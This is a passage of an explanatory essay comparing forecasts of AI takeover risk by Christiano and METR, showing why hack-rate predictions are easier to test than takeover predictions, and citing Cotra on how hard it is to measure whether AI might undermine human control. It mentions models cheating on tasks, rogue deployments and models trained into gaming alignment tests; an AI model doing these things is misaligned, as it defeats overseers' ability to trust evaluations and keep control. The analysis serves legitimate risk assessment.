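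Christiano and METR can therefore both be right. METR assessed models that existed in July 2026, while Christiano's forecast is about systems that companies may build over the next one to three years. His forecast depends on capabilities growing very fast, and METR based its assessment on their not having grown far enough yet. Neither is an extrapolation from hack rates. Someone who expects slower progress could accept all of METR's findings and still reject Christiano's numbers.

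This will be hard to settle by waiting. If you find two forecasters equally credible, and one puts the chance of a takeover next year at 10 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, a year without a takeover should raise the second forecaster's credibility only from 50 to about 52 per cent. Forecasts about hack rates are much easier to test. If one person predicts a rate of 30 per cent and another 3 per cent, the chance of seeing no cheating in 20 attempts is about 1 in 1,250 under the first forecast and more than 1 in 2 under the second.

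Forecasts of harm need intermediate predictions that people can check, such as METR's predictions about rogue deployments, but these are still rare. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but she points out that training may have taught the models to game those tests.
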